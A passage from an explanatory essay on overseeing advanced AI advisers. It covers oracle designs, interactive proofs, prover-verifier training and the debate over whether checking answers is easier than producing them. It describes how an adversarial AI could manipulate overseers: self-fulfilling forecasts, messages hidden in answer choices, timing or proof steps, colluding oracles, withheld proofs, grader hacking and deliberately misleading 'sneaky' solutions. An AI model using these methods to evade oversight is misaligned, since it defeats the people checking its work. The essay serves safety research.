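Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of values, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. Under fairly mild conditions, this set is a range. It starts at the value expected if the oracle gives no answer and ends at the value reached by publishing a forecast, updating it and publishing it again until it stops changing. For the company, the forecasts would be 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on, approaching 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5".

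### Does the oracle pursue its reward?

The argument for the counterfactual oracle assumes a system that tries to maximise R. A commenter on *Contest*, the announcement of Armstrong's 2019 competition for good questions to ask such oracles, objected to this kind of reasoning. The commenter argued that it shows a reward-seeking system would not manipulate anyone, but does not show that training will produce such a system.

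Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, lists this among the design's open problems. In the comments, Wei Dai describes two models that would behave identically in training as long as neither could tamper with the grading. One tries to match the truth, while the other tries to make the grading computer record a perfect score and would hack that computer if it could. Telling them apart requires evidence about the model's internals, so the city would again depend on tools such as probes.

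The random erasures provide some protection. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends choosing the graded cases only after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict the choice, it cannot behave well in graded cases and badly in the rest. But with an erasure rate of 1%, a single manipulative answer has a 99% chance of reaching its reader. An adviser that cares more about running the barrier's software than about its reward might still give such an answer.

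More recent work tries to train a system that has no stake in the effects of its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, contrast this with earlier attempts to contain a superintelligence that somebody had already built. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers never reward it, or choose between versions of it, on the basis of what its answers bring about. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the product of two numbers:

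- the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones at any given level of error
- the factor by which training could increase that share.

If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but have not measured either. The bound also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which could harm the city just as much.

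### Grading answers against the truth

A counterfactual oracle needs somebody to find out the truth even when nobody has read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment works. The answer is useful only if people test the treatment whenever the device erases the answer. The city could ask how a model of the barrier would perform in a wave tank, and commit to running the test after every erasure. If the test costs $2 million and the erasure rate is 1%, this adds an average of $20,000 per question. The oracle would also learn slowly, since 10,000 questions would give it only about 100 graded answers.

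After an erasure, the city must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world shaped by the second's answer, and the protection against manipulation could fail. Other people's oracles cause the same problem. A commenter on Wei Dai's post imagines several groups that each use an oracle to predict the stock market. When one group's device erases an answer, the other groups' answers still move prices, so the oracles may learn manipulative predictions from one another.

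Holtman's version doesn't actually erase any answers. The oracle works out its answer using a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, while the overseer actually reads every answer. But the oracle then has to predict what would happen in a situation that never occurs in its data. Holtman suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to some unrelated question, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

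### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only give answers from a list that the overseer considers safe. People read every answer, and the oracle receives its reward when the outcome is known. If the question is which of eight companies' shares will do best next week, the reward could be (8 − r) / 7, where r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The oracle would receive 1 for choosing the best company, 0.71 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

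This design still gives the oracle an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, because investors may buy whatever shares it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which announcing an answer does not change which answer is best. The design's protection comes from limiting the oracle to a small number of possible answers.

The size of a channel is measured in bits. A choice among n answers carries log₂ n bits, so a choice among eight permitted answers carries 3 bits. Engineers can ask, for each of the eight, what would happen if the oracle chose it for the worst possible reason. But the answers to 1,000 such questions carry 3,000 bits, enough for 375 characters of ordinary text at eight bits per character. Nobody can inspect every possible series of 1,000 answers, because the number of them has 904 digits.

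An oracle that also optimizes for accuracy can hide less information than this, because it can encode a message only where two answers are about equally defensible. If 100 questions in 1,000 have two such answers, it can hide about 100 bits. It may not need a hidden message to have influence, since many small recommendations that favor the same outcome can change what a city builds.

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to stop answers from combining into a dangerous message by making the reward episodic, so that an oracle maximizes only its reward for the current question. This may not be enough if several oracles work on one problem. Suppose the overseer trusts any message of up to 5 bits and wants to choose among 1,024 answers, which takes 10 bits. She could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if she can check and reward the first half before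 she runs the second oracle. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

Timing can carry information too. If an oracle with eight permitted answers can also choose any second within ten minutes to reply, it has 4,800 distinguishable responses, or about 12 bits. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano prevents this by having a filter report the result after exactly ten minutes, regardless of when the system finishes.

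Restricting an adviser to a short list of answers is unsafe if any answer on the list is dangerous. The choice between the barrier, the walls and the marsh carries less than 2 bits, but that is enough for an adviser that wants the barrier built so that it can run the control software. Someone who accepts single moves from a chess adviser of unknown loyalty has the same problem. The list also prevents the adviser from proposing a better design that nobody in the city has thought of, and from giving the engineers calculations to check. If the engineers read its chain of thought to make up for this, the adviser can again communicate far more than a choice from the list, which is what the list was meant to prevent.

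### Passing on only a unique, verified answer

Some problems have solutions that a program can verify, such as a mathematical proof written for a proof checker. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano proposed that people should see a dangerous system's answer only if it passes such a check. If the problem has only one correct answer, the system can give that answer or none. If several answers would pass, the system can influence people by choosing among them. For example, a valid proof can contain a message spelled out in unnecessary steps.

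*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes a way to remove this freedom. The overseer asks a series of systems, each of which will be destroyed if it fails, for a proof that meets a stated condition. A filter checks each proof and returns only "yes" or "no". She first asks for a one-digit proof, then a two-digit proof, and so on. Suppose the first "yes" comes at three digits. She then asks for a three-digit proof that starts with 0 (no), 1 (yes), 10 (yes), 100 (no) and 101 (yes). The result is the shortest proof the systems could find and, among proofs of that length, the first in numerical order, so none of the systems chose it. Christiano estimates that a faster version could extract a proof a trillion digits long in about 80 questions.

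The filter can verify a proof but not a "no" answer, because the system may have found a proof and withheld it. Several systems could withhold the short proofs and accept destruction until the search reached a longer proof that contained their message. Christiano had assumed that no system would sacrifice itself in this way, but after readers objected, he added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". A commenter on *Contest* suggested also requiring the system to prove to the checker that its answer is the shortest possible, without any human seeing that second proof. This would work only where such a proof exists and the system can find it.

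A unique answer can still be harmful. In Christiano's example, if almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity, a cure that nobody selected would probably do so too. The check protects people only from dangers that somebody has written it to detect. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) concentrates on oracles for mathematics, where people can state the requirements exactly and theorem provers can check the work.

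### What the city could ask

The flood question has parts that suit different designs.

| Part of the question | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle | Unique, verified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next winter's highest tide | Yes, because a gauge settles it within a year | Yes, from a list of height ranges | No, because no program can check it in advance |
| How a model barrier performs in a wave tank | Yes, if the city runs the test after every erasure | Yes, from a list such as "holds" or "fails", followed by the test | No, because the result depends on a physical test |
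| The cheapest wall layout that meets written rules | Possible, but a program can check the answer at once | Only if engineers can list the layouts | Yes, with a tie-break rule and a proof that nothing cheaper exists |
| The best of the three defences over fifty years | No, because the truth comes too late | It can name one, but nobody can grade the choice in time | No, because no program can check which is best |

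The city could replace the fifty-year outcome with something it can grade sooner. One entry in Armstrong's competition was to ask a counterfactual oracle what a committee would recommend. The city could promise that after an erasure, a panel of engineers will study the three defences for a year and vote. It could then ask the oracle to predict the vote. The city would usually get the panel's conclusion a year early and without paying for the study. But the prediction would include the panel's mistakes. If the engineers would underestimate the marsh, an oracle with a more accurate estimate would lose reward by basing its answer on that estimate.

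## What it takes to trust an answer without trusting its source

If an adviser claims that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone with a calculator can check this, whether or not the adviser is honest. An overseer who could check every answer this way would not need to monitor the adviser. But such a check has six requirements, and the city's question about flood defences fails to meet several of them.

### Six requirements

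Checking an answer requires a definite standard of correctness. The city has none while its residents disagree about how to weigh a flooded street against a lost beach. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) excludes preferences, creative work and contested judgements from its guarantees for this reason. A standard can also be definite but incomplete. If the city's written rules for the wall omit wheelchair access, an adviser can prove that a layout without it is the cheapest one allowed, and the city will still not want that layout.

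The overseer needs a check that limits how often a false claim gets through, whatever the adviser does. Cross-examination does not provide that limit. If an engineer questions the adviser about every step that looks doubtful and accepts the recommendation once she has no doubts left, nobody can say how often a false recommendation would survive, because that depends on how well the adviser argues. Using a language model as the judge does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues note that such judges tend to favour answers because of their length or position, or because the judge wrote them, and an adviser could exploit this.

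Somebody must be able to do the check. If the adviser supplies a 400-page proof that waves will not make the barrier's gates resonate, a specialist might find any error in it, but the city's engineers would be unable to follow even the first chapter.

They also need enough time. Another firm might take six months to build a second flood model, but the government grant for the project expires in six weeks.

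The check has to be independent of the adviser. If engineers compare the tide levels in an answer with a spreadsheet the adviser prepared, a match shows only that the adviser is consistent. The engineers must also choose what to check independently of the adviser, because an adviser that knows which pages they will read can put its error on another page. The adviser can still help by pointing to the record behind each figure, provided the engineers open the original.

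Finally, the check must finish before a wrong answer can do harm. A great storm would test the barrier conclusively, but only after the city had spent the money and people were living behind it. Some decisions allow much less time. If an adviser tells a dam operator to open the spillway within ten minutes, a check that takes an hour is useless.

### Interactive proofs

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak party can check the claims of a powerful one it does not trust. In an interactive proof, the powerful party (the prover) makes a claim, and the weak party (the verifier) asks it questions, some of which depend on random choices the prover cannot predict. The verifier then accepts or rejects the claim.

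Suppose a woman claims she can taste the difference between two brands of bottled water, and a friend who can't taste any difference wants to test her. He tosses a coin out of her sight to choose which brand to pour, then asks her which it is. If she were guessing, she would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. After ten correct answers he has good reason to believe her, although the two brands still taste the same to him.

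An interactive proof has two guarantees, which Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, state for a question x with one correct answer:

- Completeness: some honest prover convinces the verifier of the correct answer to x with probability 1.
- Soundness: for every wrong answer to x and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, the soundness error.

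In the tasting, s is 1/1,024. Soundness holds even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and knows everything about how the verifier works except its future random choices, so it also holds against an adviser far more capable than its overseer.

A verifier has to read all of an ordinary proof, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation. A verifier that can question the prover doesn't have to, and even a weak one can then check far more. The survey cites Shamir's 1992 theorem that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem). These problems include whether the first player can force a win in many board games, for which nobody knows a short written proof. The verifier may not even need to see the proof. *Why Philosophers Should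 Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that someone with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, could convince experts by answering random challenges, without revealing anything about the proof except a limit on its length.

### A human verifier who makes mistakes

In the classical theory, the verifier is a program that carries out every check perfectly. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person who has limited time and sometimes makes mistakes. Their prover is a language model, which they treat as having unlimited computing power. In their running example, the adviser claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, meaning that speakers and rooms are available for every session and nobody has to be in two places at once.

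Before any conversation, the organiser writes a complete list of the J requirements that the schedule must meet. In each round she draws one at random, asks the adviser for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. A single failed check leads to rejection. To decide when she has seen enough passed checks, she needs three quantities:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when she carries it out correctly. With one random draw from J requirements, q = 1 − 1/J, because at least one requirement fails if the schedule has a conflict.
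- c is the lowest chance that she carries out the check correctly.
- q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q) is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check as she actually performs it. The formula assumes the worst, that a false claim passes whenever she makes a mistake.

She keeps a score, M, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies M by 1/q̄. She accepts the claim when M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim. If M is still below 1/δ after the maximum of T rounds, she rejects the claim.

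Suppose a check catches a false claim half the time (q = 0.5) and she carries it out correctly 99% of the time (c = 0.99). Then q̄ is 0.505, and each pass multiplies the score by about 1.98. If δ is 1%, the score must reach 100. It is about 60 after six passes and 119 after seven, so she accepts after the seventh.

The soundness theorem is that, if the claim is false, then for every strategy the adviser might use,

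Pr(M reaches 1/δ within T rounds) ≤ δ.

A false claim has at most a δ chance of ever being accepted. When the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise ends the review, so the score does not grow on average. The same reasoning shows that a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100, however she decides when to stop. The rounds need not be independent, so the theorem holds even if the adviser adapts its replies to everything that has happened so far.

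The completeness theorem covers true claims. Let K be the number of rounds needed to reach the threshold, aₘ the lowest chance that an honest adviser gives an adequate reply in round m, and cₘ the value of c in that round. Then

Pr(the claim is accepted) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K.

A true claim may therefore fail in any round, either because the adviser cites the wrong record or because the organiser misreads the right one. With seven rounds, perfect replies from the adviser and c = 0.99, a true claim passes at least 93% of the time. If the replies are adequate only 99% of the time, this minimum falls to 87%.

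Only the completeness theorem assumes an honest adviser. A dishonest one can't get a false claim accepted with probability greater than δ, but it can always get a true claim rejected by answering badly. The protocol therefore doesn't protect against an adviser that withholds its best work.

Nor is δ the chance that an accepted claim is false. As with any check, that also depends on the base rate.

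The hardest quantity to justify is c. It must hold after every possible conversation, including one where the adviser's replies are accurate but laid out so that the records are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues warn that an average success rate among test participants would not establish that c holds in every case.

They did not measure c. Their simulations had no human participants and used a setup from *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one language model gives an answer with supporting claims and a second accepts it, rejects it or challenges its weakest part. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and its Haiku 4.5 checked the answers. Answers that Haiku accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's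 false initial answers unchanged but only 25% of the true ones. In two further tests, Sonnet had to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA question, and Haiku accepted it in 6% of runs in one test and 9% in the other.

These figures do not measure how reliable a human checker would be. Haiku did not carry out checks with a known q or keep a score, and it could accept an answer without asking any questions. The runs also could not reproduce a person's fatigue, wandering attention or sense of responsibility. Even as measures of soundness, the 6% and 9% cover only two ways of instructing one model to deceive another, whereas the theorem covers every strategy. Nobody has tested whether people can carry out the proposed checks reliably.

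### A schedule and a matrix product

The number of checks a reviewer needs depends on how many requirements an error violates. Suppose a schedule has 100 requirements and violates one. A reviewer who checks 44 different requirements, chosen at random, finds the violation 44% of the time. To find it 99% of the time, she has to check 99. If she also mistakes 1% of satisfied requirements for violations, a schedule with no violations has only a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) of passing all 99 checks.

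Random draws that can repeat an item are even less efficient. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. If only one question in five is a random draw and the rest follow up on the conversation, she needs 1,663, because the follow-up questions have no guaranteed chance of exposing an error. With a budget of 20 rounds, she would reject every schedule, even a good one.

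Now suppose the adviser has multiplied two large tables of numbers, or matrices, as part of a flood simulation. It claims that A times B equals C. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test such a claim in 1977 without redoing the multiplication:

1. The overseer fixes A, B and C, then draws a random column of zeros and ones, t.
2. She multiplies B by t, and then A by the result, which gives A(Bt).
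3. She multiplies C by t, which gives Ct.
4. If A(Bt) and Ct differ, the claimed product is wrong. If they match, she repeats the test with a new t.

Take two small matrices, written row by row:

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [2 0; 1 3].

Their product is [4 6; 10 12], but the adviser claims that it is C = [4 6; 10 13]. There are four possible choices of t:

| t | Bt | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
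| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Error found |

Half of the choices of t expose the error here, and at least half do for matrices of any size. If an entry is wrong, changing only the digit of t that multiplies its column from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in the entry's row by a nonzero amount, so the mismatch cannot be zero in both cases. The overseer must keep t secret until C is fixed, because an adviser that knew t would be (1, 0) could put any errors in the second column undetected.

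Each round therefore at least halves the chance of missing an error, so after seven rounds that chance is at most 1 in 128, or 0.8%. If the reviewer wrongly fails 1% of good rounds, as she did with the schedule, a correct product passes all seven rounds 93% of the time.

| Review | Chance of finding a single error | Chance that a correct answer survives |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule, 44 different checks | 44% | 64% |
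| Schedule, 99 different checks | 99% | 37% |
| Matrix product, 7 rounds | At least 99.2% | 93% |

The test also takes far fewer steps than redoing the multiplication. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about a billion steps and one round of Freivalds' test about three million. A pass shows only that the multiplication is right, so the adviser could still have chosen the wrong storm model.

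The two reviews differ because a conflict in the schedule affects one check in 100, while a wrong entry in the matrix affects at least half of all possible tests. Some interactive proofs also make an error show up in many of the possible checks, by rewriting data as a polynomial, such as the formula for a straight line or a parabola. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so comparing them at one point chosen at random from a million will almost certainly reveal that they differ. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use this method to check a long computation on a database with a single query. Human judgements do not come with a formula of this kind.

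A review needs enough rounds to stay within the limit on false acceptances, but not so many that it exceeds the limit on false rejections. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a person checks the product of two 20-by-20 matrices with a fixed amount of effort, and may accept at most 5% of false products and reject at most 10% of correct ones. The person could check the product exactly by multiplying the matrices, but Zhang and colleagues assume that people do this correctly only 93.8% of the time, so a false product could pass up to 6.2% of the time. Five rounds of Freivalds' test with the same total effort lower that bound to 3.3%, and a correct product passes at least 91% of the time. Under their assumptions, four rounds would be too few and six too many. If multiplying the matrices were half as demanding as they assume, the single exact check would also meet both limits.

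### Answers that tolerate a few errors

The schedule is hard to check because one violated requirement makes the whole claim false. Many other answers can still hold when some of the evidence for them is wrong. Suppose the adviser's case for the barrier rests on 1,000 simulated storms, and the barrier would still come out ahead if any 50 of the results were wrong. The engineers then only need to rule out that more than 5% of the results are wrong, not that any are.

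Chen and colleagues use this idea to build an interactive proof for tasks that depend partly on human judgement, such as deciding whether every passage of a long contract is correct. No interactive proof can work for all such tasks, because when the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. A debate between two AI systems avoids this problem, but it assumes the two are equally able and one is truthful. Chen and colleagues use only one system and require the result to be robust, meaning it stays the same if a small share of the judgements change.

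In one version, the adviser first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of all its intermediate results, which stops it from changing them later. It then proves that these results lead to the stated conclusion. The overseer waits until then to choose a random sample of results to check. If the results for more than 5% of the storms are wrong, a sample of 40 will contain no wrong result at most 13% of the time, and a sample of 90 less than 1% of the time, even if there are a million storms.

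This model defines human judgements as correct, so it leaves out the checker's own mistakes, which would matter in practice. A reviewer who wrongly fails 1% of good items would pass a sound set of storms only 40% of the time after 90 checks. To avoid this, the city could allow a few failures and take a larger sample to compensate. Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgements more robust by asking several people and taking the majority view, but they leave open which real tasks are robust enough for the method.

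### Training systems to give checkable answers

An overseer's job is easier if the adviser has learned to write answers that a weaker party can check. Training only for correct answers can make them harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model at OpenAI to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded only the final answer. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, used several methods on the same problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

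They then tried a training game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover is then rewarded for solutions that the verifier finds convincing, which must be correct if the prover is playing a helpful role and incorrect if it is playing a sneaky one. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so that it learns to spot them.

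Over several rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate. People also judged its solutions faster and more accurately, which was surprising because it had been trained against a small model. But the sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in a pilot study that had some design flaws. The same training can therefore produce a system that is good at misleading its readers.

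The verifiers became harder to fool, but this does not make them sound in the sense of an interactive proof. Kirchner and colleagues tested them against three kinds of attack and acknowledge that there is no simple way to show that a verifier would withstand every sneaky prover. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust. This may be because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model that resembles it, which would mean that the verifier was not independent enough of the prover.

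Training for checkability also reduced accuracy. According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct. They avoid this loss by dividing the work between a solver, trained only to be correct, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solution in a checkable form without changing its answer. In their experiments on school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single prover trained in roughly the older way reached 22.3%. Some of that gap may be because the single prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

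Amit and colleagues keep the verifier fixed and train only the model that answers, which they call a self-proving model. Someone first writes a verification program for one kind of question and proves that its soundness error is small. The model then learns to answer those questions and prove to the program that its answers are correct. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also distinguishes hand-written verifiers from verifiers that learn.

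Amit and colleagues trained a small model to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, for example, the model can supply the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. A verifier checks the arithmetic and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

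There are two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, it imitates conversations in which a prover convinced the verifier. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it produces its own conversations and learns to produce more like the ones the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues count reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of the second method.

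A self-proving model can still fail often. If it convinces the verifier on 90% of questions and the soundness error is 1%, at least 89% of its answers are correct on average over the kind of questions used to measure it. The verifier's guarantee, however, applies to each question. Amit and colleagues give the example of Alice, who needs one answer in a high-risk setting. She can infer little about that answer from the model's average score, but if the answer is wrong, the verifier will reject it with high probability, and she can try again or find a better model.

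Systems that write proofs for a proof checker fit the same definition. As with Christiano's filter, the city could use such a system to find the cheapest wall layout but not to choose among the three defences. The protocols of Chen and colleagues have a similar limit, because the verifier needs a description of the computation that would produce the right answer, even if it could never run that computation. They list as an open problem how to verify work on tasks that people do not know how to do.

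## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Freivalds' test checks the product of two large matrices with a small fraction of the work it takes to multiply them. If people could check most advice this cheaply, they could use an adviser far more capable than themselves without having to trust it. The case for relying on output evaluation in this way has three premises:

1. Checking an answer usually costs less than producing it.
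2. Most of the advice people need is of this kind.
3. The properties people can check are the ones that matter.

Christiano is the best-known defender of this reasoning, and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of their disagreements about AI to how easy each thinks checking is. If checking is easy, people can hand difficult work to AI, including research on AI safety, and keep only the results that pass. Otherwise, the work will come back with flaws they don't know how to look for.

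### Halting programs and piles of sand

Wentworth's best-known counterexample to the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a word and stops is enough, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Christiano replied that the same argument could be made about a pile of sand. If a customer orders a pile more than six inches tall and the worker brings one of 6.0000001 inches, the customer needs very precise instruments and a precise definition of "tall" to check it. But the worker can make a twelve-inch pile, so the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who has ordered a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. She doesn't need a method that works on every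 possible answer, as long as she can recognise some of the good ones.

She can also ask for supporting evidence. It is easy to produce a number that is the product of two primes, for example by multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633. Someone who sees only the result has to find the factors to confirm that it is such a product, and for a number with hundreds of digits this can take an enormous amount of computing. If the two factors are supplied, she only has to multiply them and run a quick test that both are prime.

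In theory, checking an answer never has to be harder than producing it, because the checker can always redo the work. This does not help an overseer who is less capable than the adviser. For example, an engineer who does not know how to design a flood barrier cannot check a design by making her own.

Wentworth responded to the sand pile by arguing that an adversary would look for a program that seems obviously to halt but doesn't, rather than a borderline case, so the customer would see no reason to send it back. Christiano expected that somebody else could then explain the trick to the customer. It is very hard to tell whether software has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a flaw that somebody has found. He challenged critics to produce a flaw that remains hard to confirm after somebody has pointed it out.

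Wentworth thought the lack of such examples was weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately unreadable code. He also cited juries, which he considers so unreliable that jurors must sometimes be unable to see a real error in one lawyer's case even when the other lawyer exposes it. But juries may be unreliable for other reasons, so this evidence is weak too.

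Christiano's reply works well if the adviser is honest, but an overseer who sends back whatever she can't follow will also send back good answers. If the best barrier design can be shown to be safe only by a 400-page proof about resonance, the city will end up with a worse design that its engineers understand.

### What kind of advice do people need?

Wentworth supports his view with an example from his own house. If he thoroughly researched a random possession, such as the refrigerator or the carpet, he would expect to find faults that he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers who do not know what to look for cannot reward a better product, so manufacturers have little reason to make one. For the same reason, he expects research that people outsource to AI systems to have hidden faults.

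Some commenters on Wentworth's post disagreed. One wrote that when they learned more about a popular product, they usually found clever ideas in it that a buyer would never have thought of. Defenders of the argument also point out that hidden faults show that checking is hard, but the argument only requires it to be easier than producing. For example, someone who cannot judge a refrigerator would be much worse at building one.

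That answer works well for refrigerators, because a hidden fault might waste some electricity but still leave the buyer better off than with no refrigerator. It is less reassuring for a flood barrier. The city needs the barrier to hold, and knowing that its own engineers would have designed a worse one helps little. If the adviser is adversarial, one unnoticed fault could also outweigh everything that is right in the advice.

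People can often recognize bad advice later by its results. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gives the example of a company that hires a poor head of marketing and eventually notices that it has no new customers. The commenter makes an exception for bridge design, where failure is far off and catastrophic. The same exception applies to flood defences.

Even a failure may not show which advice was bad. Wentworth imagines a product that has parts made by 100 workers and fails if any one of them makes a mistake. When it fails, the worker who built one connector has no idea whether the connector was to blame, and finding out would be a large and expensive project. If the barrier let the sea through in its first great storm, the city might have the same trouble working out whether the forecast, the gates or the maintenance was to blame.

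An answer may also be impossible to check because people cannot say clearly enough what they want. Suppose an AI system gives Wentworth a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is the best for him, according to his own long-term values. He says he could not verify the proof, because he does not understand his values well enough to recognise a wrong assumption about them. He gives this as an example of a problem outside NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. One commenter objected that it is not a problem in that sense. People can often describe a method that would solve a mathematical problem outside NP given enough time, but nobody can describe such a method for choosing the refrigerator. The commenter is right about the terminology, but the objection implies that the practical difficulty is worse, since faster computers would not help.

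### Confirming that nothing is missing

Suppose the adviser's sixty pages never mention the river, whose water collects behind the barrier when it closes against a storm. If a reviewer points out the omission, the engineers can confirm in an afternoon that it matters. A river that carries 200 cubic metres a second brings 8.64 million cubic metres in twelve hours, which would raise the water in a ten-square-kilometre basin by about 86 centimetres. But if the reviewer reports that nothing is missing, the engineers can't confirm that with a similar calculation. They would have to think of everything the answer could have included.

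Wentworth raised this difficulty about AI systems that do research. If he asks a system whether a paper is missing an important idea and it names one, he can usually confirm that the idea matters, but if it replies that the paper looks good, he can't confirm that answer. He already has this problem with language models, which sometimes praise a theory of his without mentioning that it is based on a confusion.

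Asking for another flaw after each correction does not solve the problem. The city could continue until the reviewer reports no more flaws, but there could still be some that the reviewer cannot see or does not want to mention.

One proposal is to train AI systems intensively to raise useful considerations, in the hope that they will cover everything important. Wentworth objected that this plan rests on hope because it depends on an assumption nobody can verify. Carlsmith thought that if a system is not deliberately withholding anything, the difficulty resembles one that developers face in other work. For instance, they might ask an AI system for a more efficient network design, and they can test whatever it suggests.

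The comparison holds only for some omissions. The developers lose an improvement if the system fails to suggest a better network design, but the town may flood from behind if the flood adviser fails to mention the river. A complete list of requirements, like the conference organiser's in Zhang and colleagues' protocol, would remove the problem, but somebody would have to know that the list was complete.

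### A counterexample that is quick to check

AI helped to resolve the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem, in 2026, and the result is about as favourable to output evaluation as any could be. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, two different inputs that are close enough together always give different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, different inputs always give different outputs, however far apart the inputs are, and another polynomial map reverses the original.

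According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had used Fable 5 to find a counterexample. It turns three numbers, x, y and z, into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the conjecture is false. A reader can check the last formula by hand. The second input gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 and the third gives −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0.

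The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls this an extremely quick verification and explains why the map was so hard to find. For a map of this kind, the determinant could contain more than a thousand terms that vary with x, y and z, all of which must cancel. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently checked the result with Isabelle, a proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the day of the announcement.

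Understanding the counterexample took more work than checking it, and nobody needed an explanation to accept it. Tao explains it by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, which usually has three linear factors. Any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, with the other two forming the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same cubic. Tao then restricts the multiplication to a suitable three-dimensional set of inputs. He shows by calculation that this set has the required shape, but says he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why.

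The check is quick because a single counterexample refutes a claim about all maps. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions. If an adviser claimed it was true there, the adviser would have to prove it, because a list of maps that obey it would not be enough.

### Proofs and the statements they prove

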